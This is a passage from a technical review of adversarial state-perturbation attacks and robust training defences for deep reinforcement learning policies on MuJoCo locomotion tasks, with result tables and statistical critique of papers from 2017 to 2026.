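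Random noise does so little partly because its errors cancel within each reading. As calculated earlier for a linear policy, a chosen perturbation moves a motor command about six times as far as noise on Hopper, and 34 times as far on Humanoid. Errors also cancel over time. Twenty-five successive false readings that push the robot the same way have 25 times the effect of one, while 25 pushes in random directions typically have only 5 times the effect. Multiplying this fivefold difference by the factor of six on Hopper gives a chosen perturbation about 30 times the effect of noise, though this is only a rough guide because effects on a real gait do not simply add. Reacher is the exception, because with a budget of 1.5 standard deviations even random errors are large enough to make the arm miss.

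The PPO policy on Humanoid earned a higher return under random noise than without it. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers attributed small gains of this kind to chance. The standard deviation of the returns was 1,074 without an attack and 87 under noise, so the test without an attack probably included a few early falls, which could explain its lower return.

The table's critic-guided results come from two different attacks, one using Q against DDPG and the other using V against PPO. On Ant, the Q attack does as much damage to DDPG as MAD does. The V attack lowers PPO's return on Walker2d by less than 1 per cent. The researchers suggested to the reviewers that the V attack can help a PPO policy, because a robot that acts as if it were in a bad state acts more cautiously.

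MAD does nearly as much damage as the strongest attack on Ant, Reacher and Humanoid, the three tasks where the budget allows the longest perturbations (1.45 normalized units or more). On Hopper, Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, where perturbations are limited to 0.60 or less, MAD is far weaker than robust Sarsa. A likely explanation is that a long perturbation can distort the motor commands so badly that almost any distortion is harmful, while an attacker limited to a short one has to choose a harmful direction. Zhang and colleagues also computed upper bounds on the KL divergence that any false reading could cause in the vanilla PPO policies. The bound is about 32 on Hopper and Walker2d and 925,140 on Humanoid. Such bounds can be very loose, but a gap this wide is consistent with the explanation.

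On Walker2d, MAD does no more damage to the PPO policy than random noise. The average return drops by only 150, but the standard deviation rises from 38 to 716. Two early falls in 50 episodes, each with a return of about 900, would produce almost exactly these figures, so the attack apparently ends a few episodes early and leaves most unaffected.

The Robust Sarsa attack ends nearly all episodes early. Returns under this attack vary so little on Walker2d and Hopper that the robot must fail at about the same point each time. If Hopper kept earning its usual reward of 3.2 per step until it fell, a return of 779 would correspond to about 245 steps, or two seconds.

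### Falls and other budgets

Return depends on both speed and survival, so the researchers also gave the reviewers the share of 50 episodes in which the robot did not fall. On Ant, the vanilla DDPG policy kept the robot upright in 56 per cent of episodes without an attack and in none under attack, while SA-DDPG kept it upright in every episode, with or without an attack. On Humanoid, the vanilla PPO policy kept the robot upright in 2 per cent of episodes without an attack and in none under attack, while SA-PPO did so in 68 per cent without an attack and 34 per cent under attack.

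The Humanoid fall rates do not fit the returns in the published paper. One of the two SA-PPO policies there has an average return of 6,624 without an attack and a standard deviation of 26, which is far too small for a robot that falls in a third of its episodes, so the fall rates probably describe other policies. According to the paper, training settings from earlier work gave a vanilla Humanoid return of only about 2,000, and a new search for settings raised it to about 5,000.

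Zhang and colleagues also attacked PPO and SA-PPO policies over a range of budgets ε and plotted the return at each. Robust Sarsa and the combined attack were typically the strongest, though MAD was competitive on vanilla policies. The lowest return of the SA-PPO policies was above that of the vanilla policies at every ε tested. The curves matter because the main comparison uses the same ε that the SA-PPO policies were trained with, which could have favoured them.

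### How far to trust the figures

Fifty episodes are enough to establish the large losses but not to rank attacks of similar strength. Without an attack, the vanilla DDPG policy's return on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,418, so its average has a standard error of about 200. The apparent loss of 306 under MAD is about one standard error of the difference, and the gap between robust Sarsa (959) and the combined attack (790) is even smaller. On Ant, the critic-guided attack, MAD and the combined attack are also too close to rank.

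These standard deviations describe variation between episodes of one policy. They don't include variation between training runs, which is often large in reinforcement learning. For DDPG, the researchers ranked the 11 policies from each method by their return under the strongest attack and reported the median policy. This prevents them from picking a lucky run, but that policy may have an unusual return without an attack, so the difference between its two returns may not be a typical loss. The PPO table has no note that its policies were selected this way. Box plots of the repeated runs support the overall result for both algorithms, since the median and both quartiles of the attack return are higher for the defended policies than for the vanilla ones.

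Some of the vanilla policies earn low returns even without an attack, which limits how much they can lose. DDPG earns 1,870 on Walker2d, where PPO earns 4,620. On Ant, DDPG earns 1,487. The researchers also tested soft actor-critic (SAC) for their reply to the reviewers, and its Ant policy earned 5,236. Under the strongest attack, the SAC policy fell to −212, a loss of more than 5,400 points, while the DDPG policy fell to 142, a loss of about 1,350. SAC also fell from 3,494 to 808 on Hopper and from 4,371 to 1,725 on Walker2d. Each of these figures is for the median of 11 training runs.

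Reporting the lowest return across several attacks guards against the failure of any one attack. On InvertedPendulum, four of the five attacks make the vanilla policy look perfectly robust. But another attack could still push the return below the lowest one reported. On Humanoid, the attack using the plain Sarsa critic described earlier reduced the return more than any of the five did.

### Adversarial training, SA-PPO and SA-DDPG

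Zhang and colleagues compared the vanilla policies with policies defended in two ways. Adversarial training uses the critic-guided attack to alter the readings during half or all of the training steps. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG penalise changes in the action. Their "search" versions compute this penalty with MAD's noisy gradient search, and their "bound" versions use convex relaxation. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the five attacks.

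| Task | Vanilla | Adversarial, half | Adversarial, all | SA, search | SA, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 6 → 4 | 3523 → 1403 | 3704 → 1224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | −113 → −115 | 4912 → 2468 | 4487 → 2076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 141 → 113 | 6624 → 6074 | 6401 → 4690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1487 → 142 | 1522 → 31 | 1082 → −52 | 2186 → 2007 | 2254 → 1820 |
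| DDPG, Hopper | 3302 → 606 | 2694 → 41 | 973 → 24 | 3068 → 1609 | 3128 → 1202 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1000 → 92 | 1000 → 39 | 1000 → 82 | 1000 → 423 | 1000 → 1000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.2 → −25.8 | −5.7 → −27.4 | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1870 → 790 | 1818 → 837 | 462 → 302 | 3318 → 1210 | 4540 → 1986 |

(The paper's summary table repeats the vanilla returns without an attack in the row for half-time adversarial training of DDPG. The figures here come from its full table.)

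After adversarial training, the PPO policies hardly move even when their state inputs are unperturbed. The DDPG policies still work, but most are no more robust than before. On InvertedPendulum, attacking half of the training steps made the policy less robust. The MAD attack has no effect on the vanilla policy but cuts the return of the adversarially trained one to 238.

The penalty works much better, though its benefit varies by environment. On Ant, SA-DDPG loses 8 or 19 per cent of its return, depending on the version, compared with 90 per cent for vanilla DDPG. On Walker2d it loses 64 or 56 per cent, about the same as vanilla DDPG's 58 per cent. The defended Walker2d policies earn more under attack only because they have higher returns without an attack. The penalty also makes training slower. According to the reply to the reviewers, training a PPO policy on Humanoid took 4.6 hours without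 it, 11 hours with the search and 20 hours with the bound.

Policies trained with this penalty resist MAD better than they resist robust Sarsa. On Hopper, the two SA-PPO policies lose 15 and 7 per cent of their return under MAD, but 60 and 67 per cent under robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa can also fail to expose weaknesses. Against the search version of SA-DDPG on Walker2d, the old critic-guided attack is the strongest, with a return of 1,210 compared with 2,224 under robust Sarsa. On InvertedPendulum, the returns for the same version are 423 and 832.

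Small changes to a policy's actions can still greatly reduce its return. Zhang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how far any false reading in the box could move the DDPG policies' actions. On Hopper, which has three motors with commands from −1 to 1, the average limit is 0.05 for the bound version of SA-DDPG and 2.6 for the vanilla policy, measured as the Euclidean length of the change across all three motors. The strongest attack still reduces the defended policy's return by 62 per cent. An error of at most a few per cent of a motor's range, repeated 125 times a second in a well-chosen direction, is apparently enough to make the one-legged robot fall. On InvertedPendulum, the defence lowers the limit only from 0.99 to 0.79, yet the defended policy never drops the pole.

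### RADIAL, WocaR and the results of 2025 and 2026

Later defences add other terms to the PPO loss. RADIAL computes the loss as if the attacker had made every better-than-average action as unlikely as the budget allows and every worse-than-average action as likely as it allows. WocaR trains an extra critic to estimate the return of each action under the worst false readings, and trains the policy to favour actions with high estimates.

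*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tests both methods alone and with the SA penalty. It also introduces three variants called RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), which adjust the weight of the robustness term during training. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial increase the weight when an estimated limit on the loss under attack exceeds a tolerated share of the return, such as 20 per cent. RaC-Mono increases it when an update may have lowered the worst-case return.

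The test is much larger than the 2020 test. For each method and task, Andam and colleagues fitted 432 robust Sarsa attackers with different settings and ran each for 1,000 episodes, which took about 172 hours of processor time. The table gives the return without an attack and then under robust Sarsa, using the 2021 budgets listed earlier.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
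| SA-PPO | 4903 → 3796 | 3555 → 1363 | 6129 → 803 |
| RADIAL | 4054 → 4028 | 3487 → 859 | 3114 → 543 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5272 → 4614 | 2877 → 1057 | 4588 → 4134 |
| WocaR | 5666 → 401 | 3317 → 596 | 6403 → 185 |
| WocaR with SA penalty | 4786 → 4397 | 3147 → 1151 | 4800 → 4444 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 → 4802 | 2276 → 1227 | 5763 → 4858 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 → 4681 | 2617 → 1526 | 5585 → 4849 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 → 4670 | 2782 → 1157 | 4434 → 2667 |

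Adding the SA penalty raises the attack return of RADIAL and WocaR on all three tasks. Andam and colleagues explain this with a new bound for each method. For RADIAL it is

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ −E[A(s,a)] / (1−γ) + α · E[ D_TV(π, π′) ]

Here J is the expected discounted return, π′ is the policy under the best possible attack, and A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average. The first average is over actions chosen under attack. RADIAL reduces the first term and the SA penalty reduces the second, so using only one leaves part of the bound uncontrolled. At γ = 0.99 the first term has a coefficient of 100, and α is 19,800 times the largest absolute value of A. The bound makes it plausible that combining the two methods helps, but it is too loose to predict by how much. The paper also restores the factor of 1/(1−γ) missing from the 2020 theorem.

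On Walker2d, WocaR on its own has the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack, at 185. Andam and colleagues report interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes, so this figure makes the attack look more consistent than it is. The standard deviation is 1,907. For example, if one episode in five earned 5,000 and the rest earned 185, the interquartile mean would be 185 and the standard deviation about 1,900, but the ordinary mean would be about 1,150.

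This difference makes the 2020 and 2026 figures hard to compare. In the new test, SA-PPO has a return of 1,363 on Hopper, which is between the returns of 1,236 and 1,403 for the two versions that Zhang and colleagues attacked with robust Sarsa. On Walker2d its return is 803, compared with 2,168 and 2,606 for the earlier versions. The lower figure could be due to the larger number of attackers, the new kind of average or a less robust policy.

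The 2020 DDPG results are for the median policy, but Andam and colleagues trained policies with many settings, discarded those that did badly against 40 robust Sarsa attackers, and reported the best of the rest. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve with careful tuning, and the same method can do much worse without it. For example, RaC-Radial's return under attack on HalfCheetah is 4,680 with a tolerated loss of 20 per cent, but only 888 with 10 per cent. The paper has no vanilla policy for comparison and does not use MAD.

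Hopper remains the hardest of these tasks to defend. The best return under attack is 1,526 in the 2026 experiments and 1,609 in the 2020 ones. A SAC policy with the SA penalty reached 1,478, not far above the roughly 1,000 that a policy gets for standing still.

Recent papers use similar budgets. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which compares SAC and PPO policies, uses the same three budgets as Andam and colleagues and adds 0.15 for Ant. Its tests include random noise, MAD, robust Sarsa and projected gradient descent on the training critic. The last attack minimizes Q for SAC but V for PPO, so it may make PPO look more robust than SAC only because V gives the attacker poor directions, as it did on Walker2d in 2020.

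### The evidence on TRPO

There is very little evidence on TRPO. Mandlekar and colleagues attacked TRPO policies in 2017 but did not report the return under false readings. Shen, Li and colleagues measured it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020), but only on Swimmer, a task in which a three-link chain propels itself through a viscous fluid.

Their attack closely resembles MAD. It uses ten steps of projected gradient ascent to find the false state, within an ℓ∞ box, that moves the action distribution furthest. It measures distance by averaging the KL divergences in the two directions. For Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, the two divergences are equal, so in that case the objective is the same as MAD's.

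Shen and colleagues compared ordinary TRPO with a version that has a smoothness penalty much like the one in SA-PPO. They trained each policy for about 500,000 steps, a quarter as many as the 2020 PPO policies had on Hopper, and ran 10 episodes per policy at each disturbance strength. Returns fell as ε increased, under both random and adversarial errors, but more slowly for the smoothed policy. The paper reports these results only as a plot. It does not mention normalizing the state, so its ε is probably in raw units and cannot be matched to the budgets above.

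Swimmer results are also weak evidence about walking tasks, because Swimmer cannot fall over. An attack can slow it down or turn it back but cannot end the episode early, whereas on Hopper the robust Sarsa attack reduces return mostly by ending episodes early. TRPO and PPO train the same kind of Gaussian policy, so there is no obvious reason to expect TRPO walking policies to be less vulnerable. But PPO policies lose between 3 and 78 per cent of their return under MAD alone, depending on the task, and a prediction for TRPO based on them could be wrong by as much.

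## Adversaries trained over whole episodes, 2019 to 2026

The critic-guided, MAD and robust Sarsa attacks all look for the most harmful false reading at the current step, then start afresh at the next. The worst single readings do not necessarily add up to the worst episode. Suppose that a robot is either upright or off balance, and that an attacker can show it the true reading or one of the false readings A, B and C:

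| True posture | Reading shown | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | true | 3 | stays upright |
| Upright | A | 1 | takes a short stride, stays upright |
| Upright | B | 3 | loses its balance |
| Off balance | true | 2 | recovers |
| Off balance | C | 0 | falls and earns nothing more |

At γ = 0.99 and without an attacker, being upright is worth 300 and being off balance is worth 299. An attacker with an exact critic values the action that A provokes at 1 + 0.99 × 300 = 298, and the action that B provokes at 3 + 0.99 × 299 = 299.01. It therefore shows A at every step, and the robot shuffles along and collects a total of 100. An attacker who plans ahead shows B, then C, and limits the total to 3. B looks almost harmless to the first attacker because the critic's values don't account for any later attack.

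In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues call attacks of this kind myopic. They sort earlier attacks into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest adversary on some task.

### The attacker's own decision problem

When the victim policy is frozen, an attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Choosing false readings then becomes a Markov decision process in its own right. The state is the true state s, the attacker's action is a false state ŝ from B(s), and the reward is −r, where r is the victim's reward. The next state follows

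p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s,a), summed over the victim's actions a

A finite decision process of this type always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, so an optimal adversary exists. Zhang and colleagues gave the equation for the victim's value under that adversary in 2020:

Ṽ(s) = min E[ R(s,a,s′) + γṼ(s′) ], with a ~ π(·|ŝ) and the minimum over all ŝ in B(s)

Anyone who knows the physics can solve this equation by guessing Ṽ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the example above, starting from 300 and 299, the first round gives 298 for upright and 0 for off balance, and the second gives 3 for upright. The first round selects the same false readings as the critic-guided attack with an exact critic, so that attack amounts to one round of this calculation.

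The three-state toy task of Zhang and colleagues, in which an attacker reduces the best policy's value from 100 to 0, works as follows. In each state the policy either stays or moves on, from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ and from S₃ back to S₁:

| True state | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0 | 1 |
| S₂ | 1 | 0 |
| S₃ | 1 | 0 |

(The paper's printed list of transitions contradicts its own rewards. This version follows the rewards and the values given in the text.)

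Without an attacker, the best policy moves in S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃, and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The attacker reports S₁ as S₂, and reports S₂ and S₃ as S₁. The policy then stays in S₁ and moves in S₂ and S₃, and earns nothing. Rewards in this task are never negative, so no adversary could do better.

A critic-guided attack would also find these false readings, because the wrong action has a value of 99 in every state and the right one 100. The example therefore shows how large the loss can be rather than the benefit of planning, and it also shows why defence is difficult. A policy that always stays is immune to the attacker and earns 100 from S₂ or S₃, but nothing from S₁. A policy that chooses at random earns 50 from every state. Zhang and colleagues use this task to prove that, under attack, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

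Part of this weakness would exist even without neural networks. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues computed the best policy for a small grid with a target and several traps, storing its action for each cell in a table. An optimal adversary that could misreport the agent's position only as a neighbouring cell repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. Making a network less sensitive to its input does not remove this kind of weakness. A controller with eight memory states, computed for the same adversary, avoided almost all the damage.

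Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the attack as a decision process and trained an adversary with DDPG. They also showed how it relates to the critic-guided attack. For a deterministic victim, the adversary's own action value is

Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −Q̃(s, π(ŝ))

where Q̃ is the victim's action value if the attack continues. The gradient with respect to the false reading has the same form as in the corrected critic-guided attack, with Q̃ in place of Q. The hard part is learning Q̃, which changes whenever the adversary changes.

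Russo and Proutiere also bounded the loss. At γ = 0.99, their bound is at most 20,000 R_max times the total variation distance, which matches the corrected constant of the 2020 theorem. They tested their adversary on mountain car, cart-pole, Pong and a lunar lander, none of which is a MuJoCo walking task. It did more damage than gradient attacks in these tests.

### Planning through a learned model

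An attacker who does not know the physics can fit a model f(s, a) that predicts the next state, then use it to look several steps ahead:

s̃₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀ + δ₀)),  s̃₂ = f(s̃₁, π(s̃₁ + δ₁)),  and so on

Every function in this chain is differentiable, so the attacker can adjust all the perturbations δ together to lower the predicted reward or steer the robot towards a chosen unsafe state. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) proposed the first two-step attack based on learned dynamics. They tested it on the MuJoCo tasks Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid, and reported that it was much more effective than model-free attacks at reducing performance and driving the robots into unsafe states. These names match DeepMind's Control Suite, so Walker and Humanoid are probably not the Gym versions of those tasks.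 Zhang and Sun left this attack out of their later comparisons, so it cannot be ranked against robust Sarsa.

The quality of the attacker's learned model may matter less than one would expect. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) uses such a model against teams of cooperating policies, including four agents that each control some of Ant's motors. The attacker searches for false readings that lead towards a failure state. A model trained with one pass over 200,000 samples was about as useful as one trained with 100 passes over a million, possibly because a gradient search depends more on the right direction than on an accurate prediction. Accuracy may matter more for long plans, because errors can compound. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is almost 11 times as large after 25 steps, or 0.2 seconds of Hopper's motion.

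### A second policy trained to attack the first

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues dropped the model and trained an adversary directly in the simulator with PPO. Their adversary for an ordinary victim is a network of the same shape as the victim's, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training works as follows:

1. The adversary reads the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the box B(s) and passes the result to the victim.
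3. The victim acts, and the simulator returns the reward r and the next state s′.
4. The adversary records s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After each batch of steps, PPO adjusts the adversary's weights to increase its own return.

PPO computes gradients through the adversary's network but not the victim's, so the attacker only needs to run the victim and observe its rewards. Zhang and colleagues call this the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the optimum. Sun and colleagues call it SA-RL.

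Training the adversary gets harder as the state vector grows. The Ant victim outputs 8 motor commands, but its adversary must learn to output 111 coordinate changes, with only their effect on reward as feedback. Many different changes lead to the same motor commands, and the adversary doesn't receive the victim's gradient, which would show which changes matter.

### A trained director and a gradient step

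Sun and colleagues split the task in two. In their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), a trained policy called the director decides which action the victim should take, and a gradient search called the actor finds a false reading that causes it. On Ant the director therefore has 8 outputs instead of 111, and on Hopper 3 instead of 11. At each control step:

1. The director reads the true state s and outputs a target action â.
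2. The actor searches B(s) for the false state ŝ that minimizes ‖π(ŝ) − â‖.
3. The victim receives ŝ and acts.
4. The director records s, â, −r and the next state, and PPO uses these records to improve it.

The second step needs the victim's weights. Unlike the MAD search, it normally has a useful gradient from the start, because the policy's action on the true reading usually differs from the target. If no perturbation within the budget produces the target action, the actor gets as close as it can.

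In the linear policy used to illustrate MAD, the second motor caused almost all the harm, but the reading MAD selected changed that motor's command by only 0.0375. A director could learn from the rewards that the second motor matters and set a large target change of (0, 1). The actor can get closest to that target at the corner (ε, ε), which changes the second command by 0.1125, three times as much.

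For finite tasks and stochastic policies, Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal adversary produces a policy on the outer boundary of the set an attacker can induce. An attacker that has chosen a direction in which to change the policy can therefore push as far as the budget permits. They also prove that an optimal director, combined with an actor that solves its problem exactly, gives an optimal attack. On MuJoCo, the director is a trained network and the actor's search is approximate, so the theorem does not guarantee that PA-AD finds the lowest return.

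### Returns for the same victims

Sun and colleagues attacked the PPO policies from the 2021 paper with the same budgets. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Task and policy | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, vanilla | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3705 | 2652 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, vanilla | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
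| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4487 | 3668 | 3808 | 2908 | 1042 |
| HalfCheetah, vanilla | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3632 | 3624 | 3283 | 3028 | 2512 |
| Ant, vanilla | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4292 | 4662 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |

Earlier attacks had already shown that the vanilla policies were fragile. Robust Sarsa removes 70 to 95 per cent of their return, and the trained adversaries remove 82 to 145 per cent (a loss above 100 per cent means the return is negative). On Hopper, the vanilla policy's return is 794 under Robust Sarsa and 160 under the trained adversary. At its usual reward of 3.2 per step, the policy would earn 160 in about 50 steps.

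The earlier figures overstated safety most for the defended policies. On Walker2d, SA-PPO appears to keep at least 82 per cent of its return under MAD and robust Sarsa, but only 23 per cent under PA-AD. On Ant, it appears to keep 79 per cent under the earlier attacks, but its return under PA-AD is far below zero. The drop is smaller on HalfCheetah (90 to 69 per cent) and on Hopper (30 to 23 per cent), where robust Sarsa had already exposed most of the weakness.

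SA-PPO still has a higher worst measured return than the vanilla policy on all four tasks. On Walker2d, its lead shrinks from about 2,300 points when each policy faces the stronger of MAD and robust Sarsa to 238 under PA-AD. On Hopper, the lead grows from 336 points to 696. A stronger attack can therefore raise or lower the estimated benefit of a defence, and it is hard to predict which from weaker attacks.

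The SA-PPO row for Walker2d may combine the normal return of a policy from the 2020 paper with attack returns from another policy. The row lists a return of 4,487 without an attack (standard deviation 61) but 4,867 under random noise (standard deviation 39), and chance cannot explain a gap that large over 50 episodes. The SA-PPO policy in the 2020 paper has the same normal return and standard deviation, but it earned 4,475 under noise and only 2,168 under robust Sarsa. If both papers did attack the same policy, robust Sarsa had already lowered its return more in 2020 than SA-RL did in 2021. PA-AD's 1,042 is the lowest return in either case.

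### Policies trained against these adversaries

Zhang and colleagues also used their adversary for training. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), updates the policy and the adversary in turn. The best version adds the SA penalty and uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings. Memory can help because a fixed adversary makes the victim's task partially observable, meaning that a single reading does not reveal the true state. Memory was not enough without adversarial training; the ordinary recurrent policy on HalfCheetah fell from 5,609 to −886 under SA-RL.

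Sun and colleagues replaced the adversary in ATLA with their own to make PA-ATLA. Both methods did well against the attack used to train them, and each had a weakness that the other attack could exploit:

| Task and training method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATLA | 3291 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3449 | 3002 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3842 | 3239 | 3663 | 1224 |
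| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 4178 | 3966 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6157 | 4806 | 5058 | 2576 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 6289 | 5226 | 4872 | 3840 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5359 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5469 | 4124 | 3694 | 2986 |

The strongest attack before PA-AD left the ATLA policy on Ant with 70 per cent of its return, while PA-AD leaves it with 4 per cent. The PA-ATLA policy on Hopper loses 27 per cent of its return to PA-AD, the type of adversary it was trained against, but 56 per cent to SA-RL. Testing it only against PA-AD would have missed just over half of that loss.

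### Cost, failed training and the minimum over attacks

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 for each victim, varying the learning rates and other settings, and reported the one that left the victim with the lowest return. If each adversary took 2 million steps, as the Hopper victim did, 100 of them would take 200 million steps, or more than 18 days of simulated time. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD converges faster than SA-RL, takes less running time and depends less on its settings, but it still needs a training run for every victim.

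Choosing the lowest of many average returns biases the result downwards, so the large number of SA-RL attempts complicates the comparison with robust Sarsa, for which Zhang and colleagues fitted 30 critics per victim. The SA-PPO policy's returns on Hopper have a standard deviation of 791 under SA-RL. If the same episodes were used for selection and reporting, the expected bias with 100 equally strong adversaries would be about 280 points, while SA-RL's apparent advantage over robust Sarsa on this policy is only 54 points.

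Training can also fail to find a strong adversary. In the 2021 results, robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL on 5 of 28 victims, three on Walker2d and two on HalfCheetah. Chance could account for four of these cases, because the gaps are less than two standard errors. The fifth is the ATLA policy on Walker2d, whose reward was 3,239 under robust Sarsa and 3,663 under SA-RL. Four of the five victims had been trained with ATLA. A robust victim's reward changes little under the adversary's early, weak attacks, so the adversary has little to learn from. Robust Sarsa can follow gradients through the victim from the start.

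PA-AD also fails in some cases. On the vanilla HalfCheetah policy, the return under PA-AD is 304 points higher than under SA-RL, a gap of about six standard errors. PA-AD's director and actor therefore cannot both have found their optimum.

Zhang and colleagues therefore judge each policy by its lowest return over all the attacks they ran. Within a year, the PA-AD attack lowered several of these minimum returns. The 2026 figures from Andam and colleagues may also overstate robustness, because all their attackers used robust Sarsa.

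Sun and colleagues rank the defended policies by their average return over five attacks, one of which is random noise. Resisting attacks that no competent attacker would choose raises a policy's average, so this ranking can reverse the order given by minimum return. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224).

### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

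*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a white-box attack designed to cause long-term damage instead of following local gradients one step at a time. SA-RL and PA-AD already target long-term damage by learning from rewards accumulated under continuing attack.

Attacks still commonly look only one step ahead. The 2026 attack by Fan and colleagues, which does not use MuJoCo locomotion, looks one step ahead with a learned model of the physics and restarts its search at every control step. The gradient passes through an imitation of the victim and then through the physics model. Such an attacker may miss reading B in the example at the start of this section, because that reading does no harm until the following step.

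*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, uses the MuJoCo task HalfCheetah, but its purpose is to train robust policies. It adjusts the strength of the attack, on the grounds that damage compounds over an episode. An attack that is too strong may make the task unsolvable and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while the policy learns little from a weak one. Strong adversaries do not always prevent learning, however. Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA training converged reliably on all four tasks, although they gave it 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. An attack that deliberately leaves some reward within reach is suited to training, but the policy's return under that attack cannot be used to estimate the worst case.

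## Comparison with attacks on pixel inputs

The losses on Hopper show that a short state vector, in this case 11 numbers, does not protect a policy from attack. It is harder to establish whether policies with pixel inputs are even more vulnerable. An early reason to expect this was an argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, cited by Pattanaik and colleagues in 2017, that images are vulnerable because they have so many inputs. The same argument implies that Hopper should be hard to attack.

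### The dimension argument

The argument starts from a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The signed-gradient step changes its output by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m,

where m is the average size of a weight. Each change is tiny, but there are n of them. If m were the same for every network, the product εn would measure the attacker's power. The table gives this product and also ε√n, which follows from a more realistic assumption about the weights.

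| Input | n | ε | εn | ε√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari frame, 84 × 84 grey pixels | 7,056 | 1/255 | 27.7 | 0.33 |
| Hopper state vector | 11 | 0.075 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid state vector | 376 | 0.075 | 28.2 | 1.45 |

By the first measure, an attack on Hopper has 3 per cent of the power of an attack on an Atari frame, while an attack on Humanoid has slightly more power than the Atari attack. But the figures are in different units. The Atari figure, 27.7, is a sum of fractions of the brightness range, because pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Humanoid figure, 28.2, is a sum of standard deviations. If each pixel's brightness had a standard deviation of 0.2, the Atari figure would be 138 standard deviations. However, many Atari pixels show a background that never changes, so converting their values would require dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

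The assumption about m is also doubtful. A layer with n inputs usually starts with random weights proportional in size to 1/√n, so that its output doesn't grow with n. The attack's effect is then proportional to ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that many standard architectures follow this square-root rule before training, where earlier work had predicted linear growth. By this measure, the Atari frame is close to Hopper, and Humanoid is more than four times as vulnerable as either. Measuring the pixels in units of their standard deviation, taken as 0.2, would raise the Atari figure to 1.65, slightly above Humanoid's. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of units and on the weights.

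Training then changes the weights, and correlations between inputs make the input count harder to interpret. If an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a block of four, a linear model can produce the same output by putting a quarter of the original weight on each copy. The image now has four times as many inputs, but an attack with the same ε has the same effect. Neighbouring pixels in a real frame are often near-copies, so 7,056 may greatly overstate the number of separate ways to influence the policy. But correlated inputs can also have large weights that cancel on true images and add up under attack, as in the earlier state-vector example.

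### Evidence from image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers support a weaker version of the argument. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of inputs but largely keeps the content. Across several kinds of network, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as the resolution rose. Forcing the classifier into a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the gap narrowed at higher resolutions. This could matter for attacks such as PA-AD, which steer a policy towards a chosen action.

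The cause remains uncertain. Several theorems derive the vulnerability from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but they assume that the images of each class are spread widely through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found instead that each class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space as the resolution rose. They leave open whether the geometry, the data or the design of the networks explains the trend.

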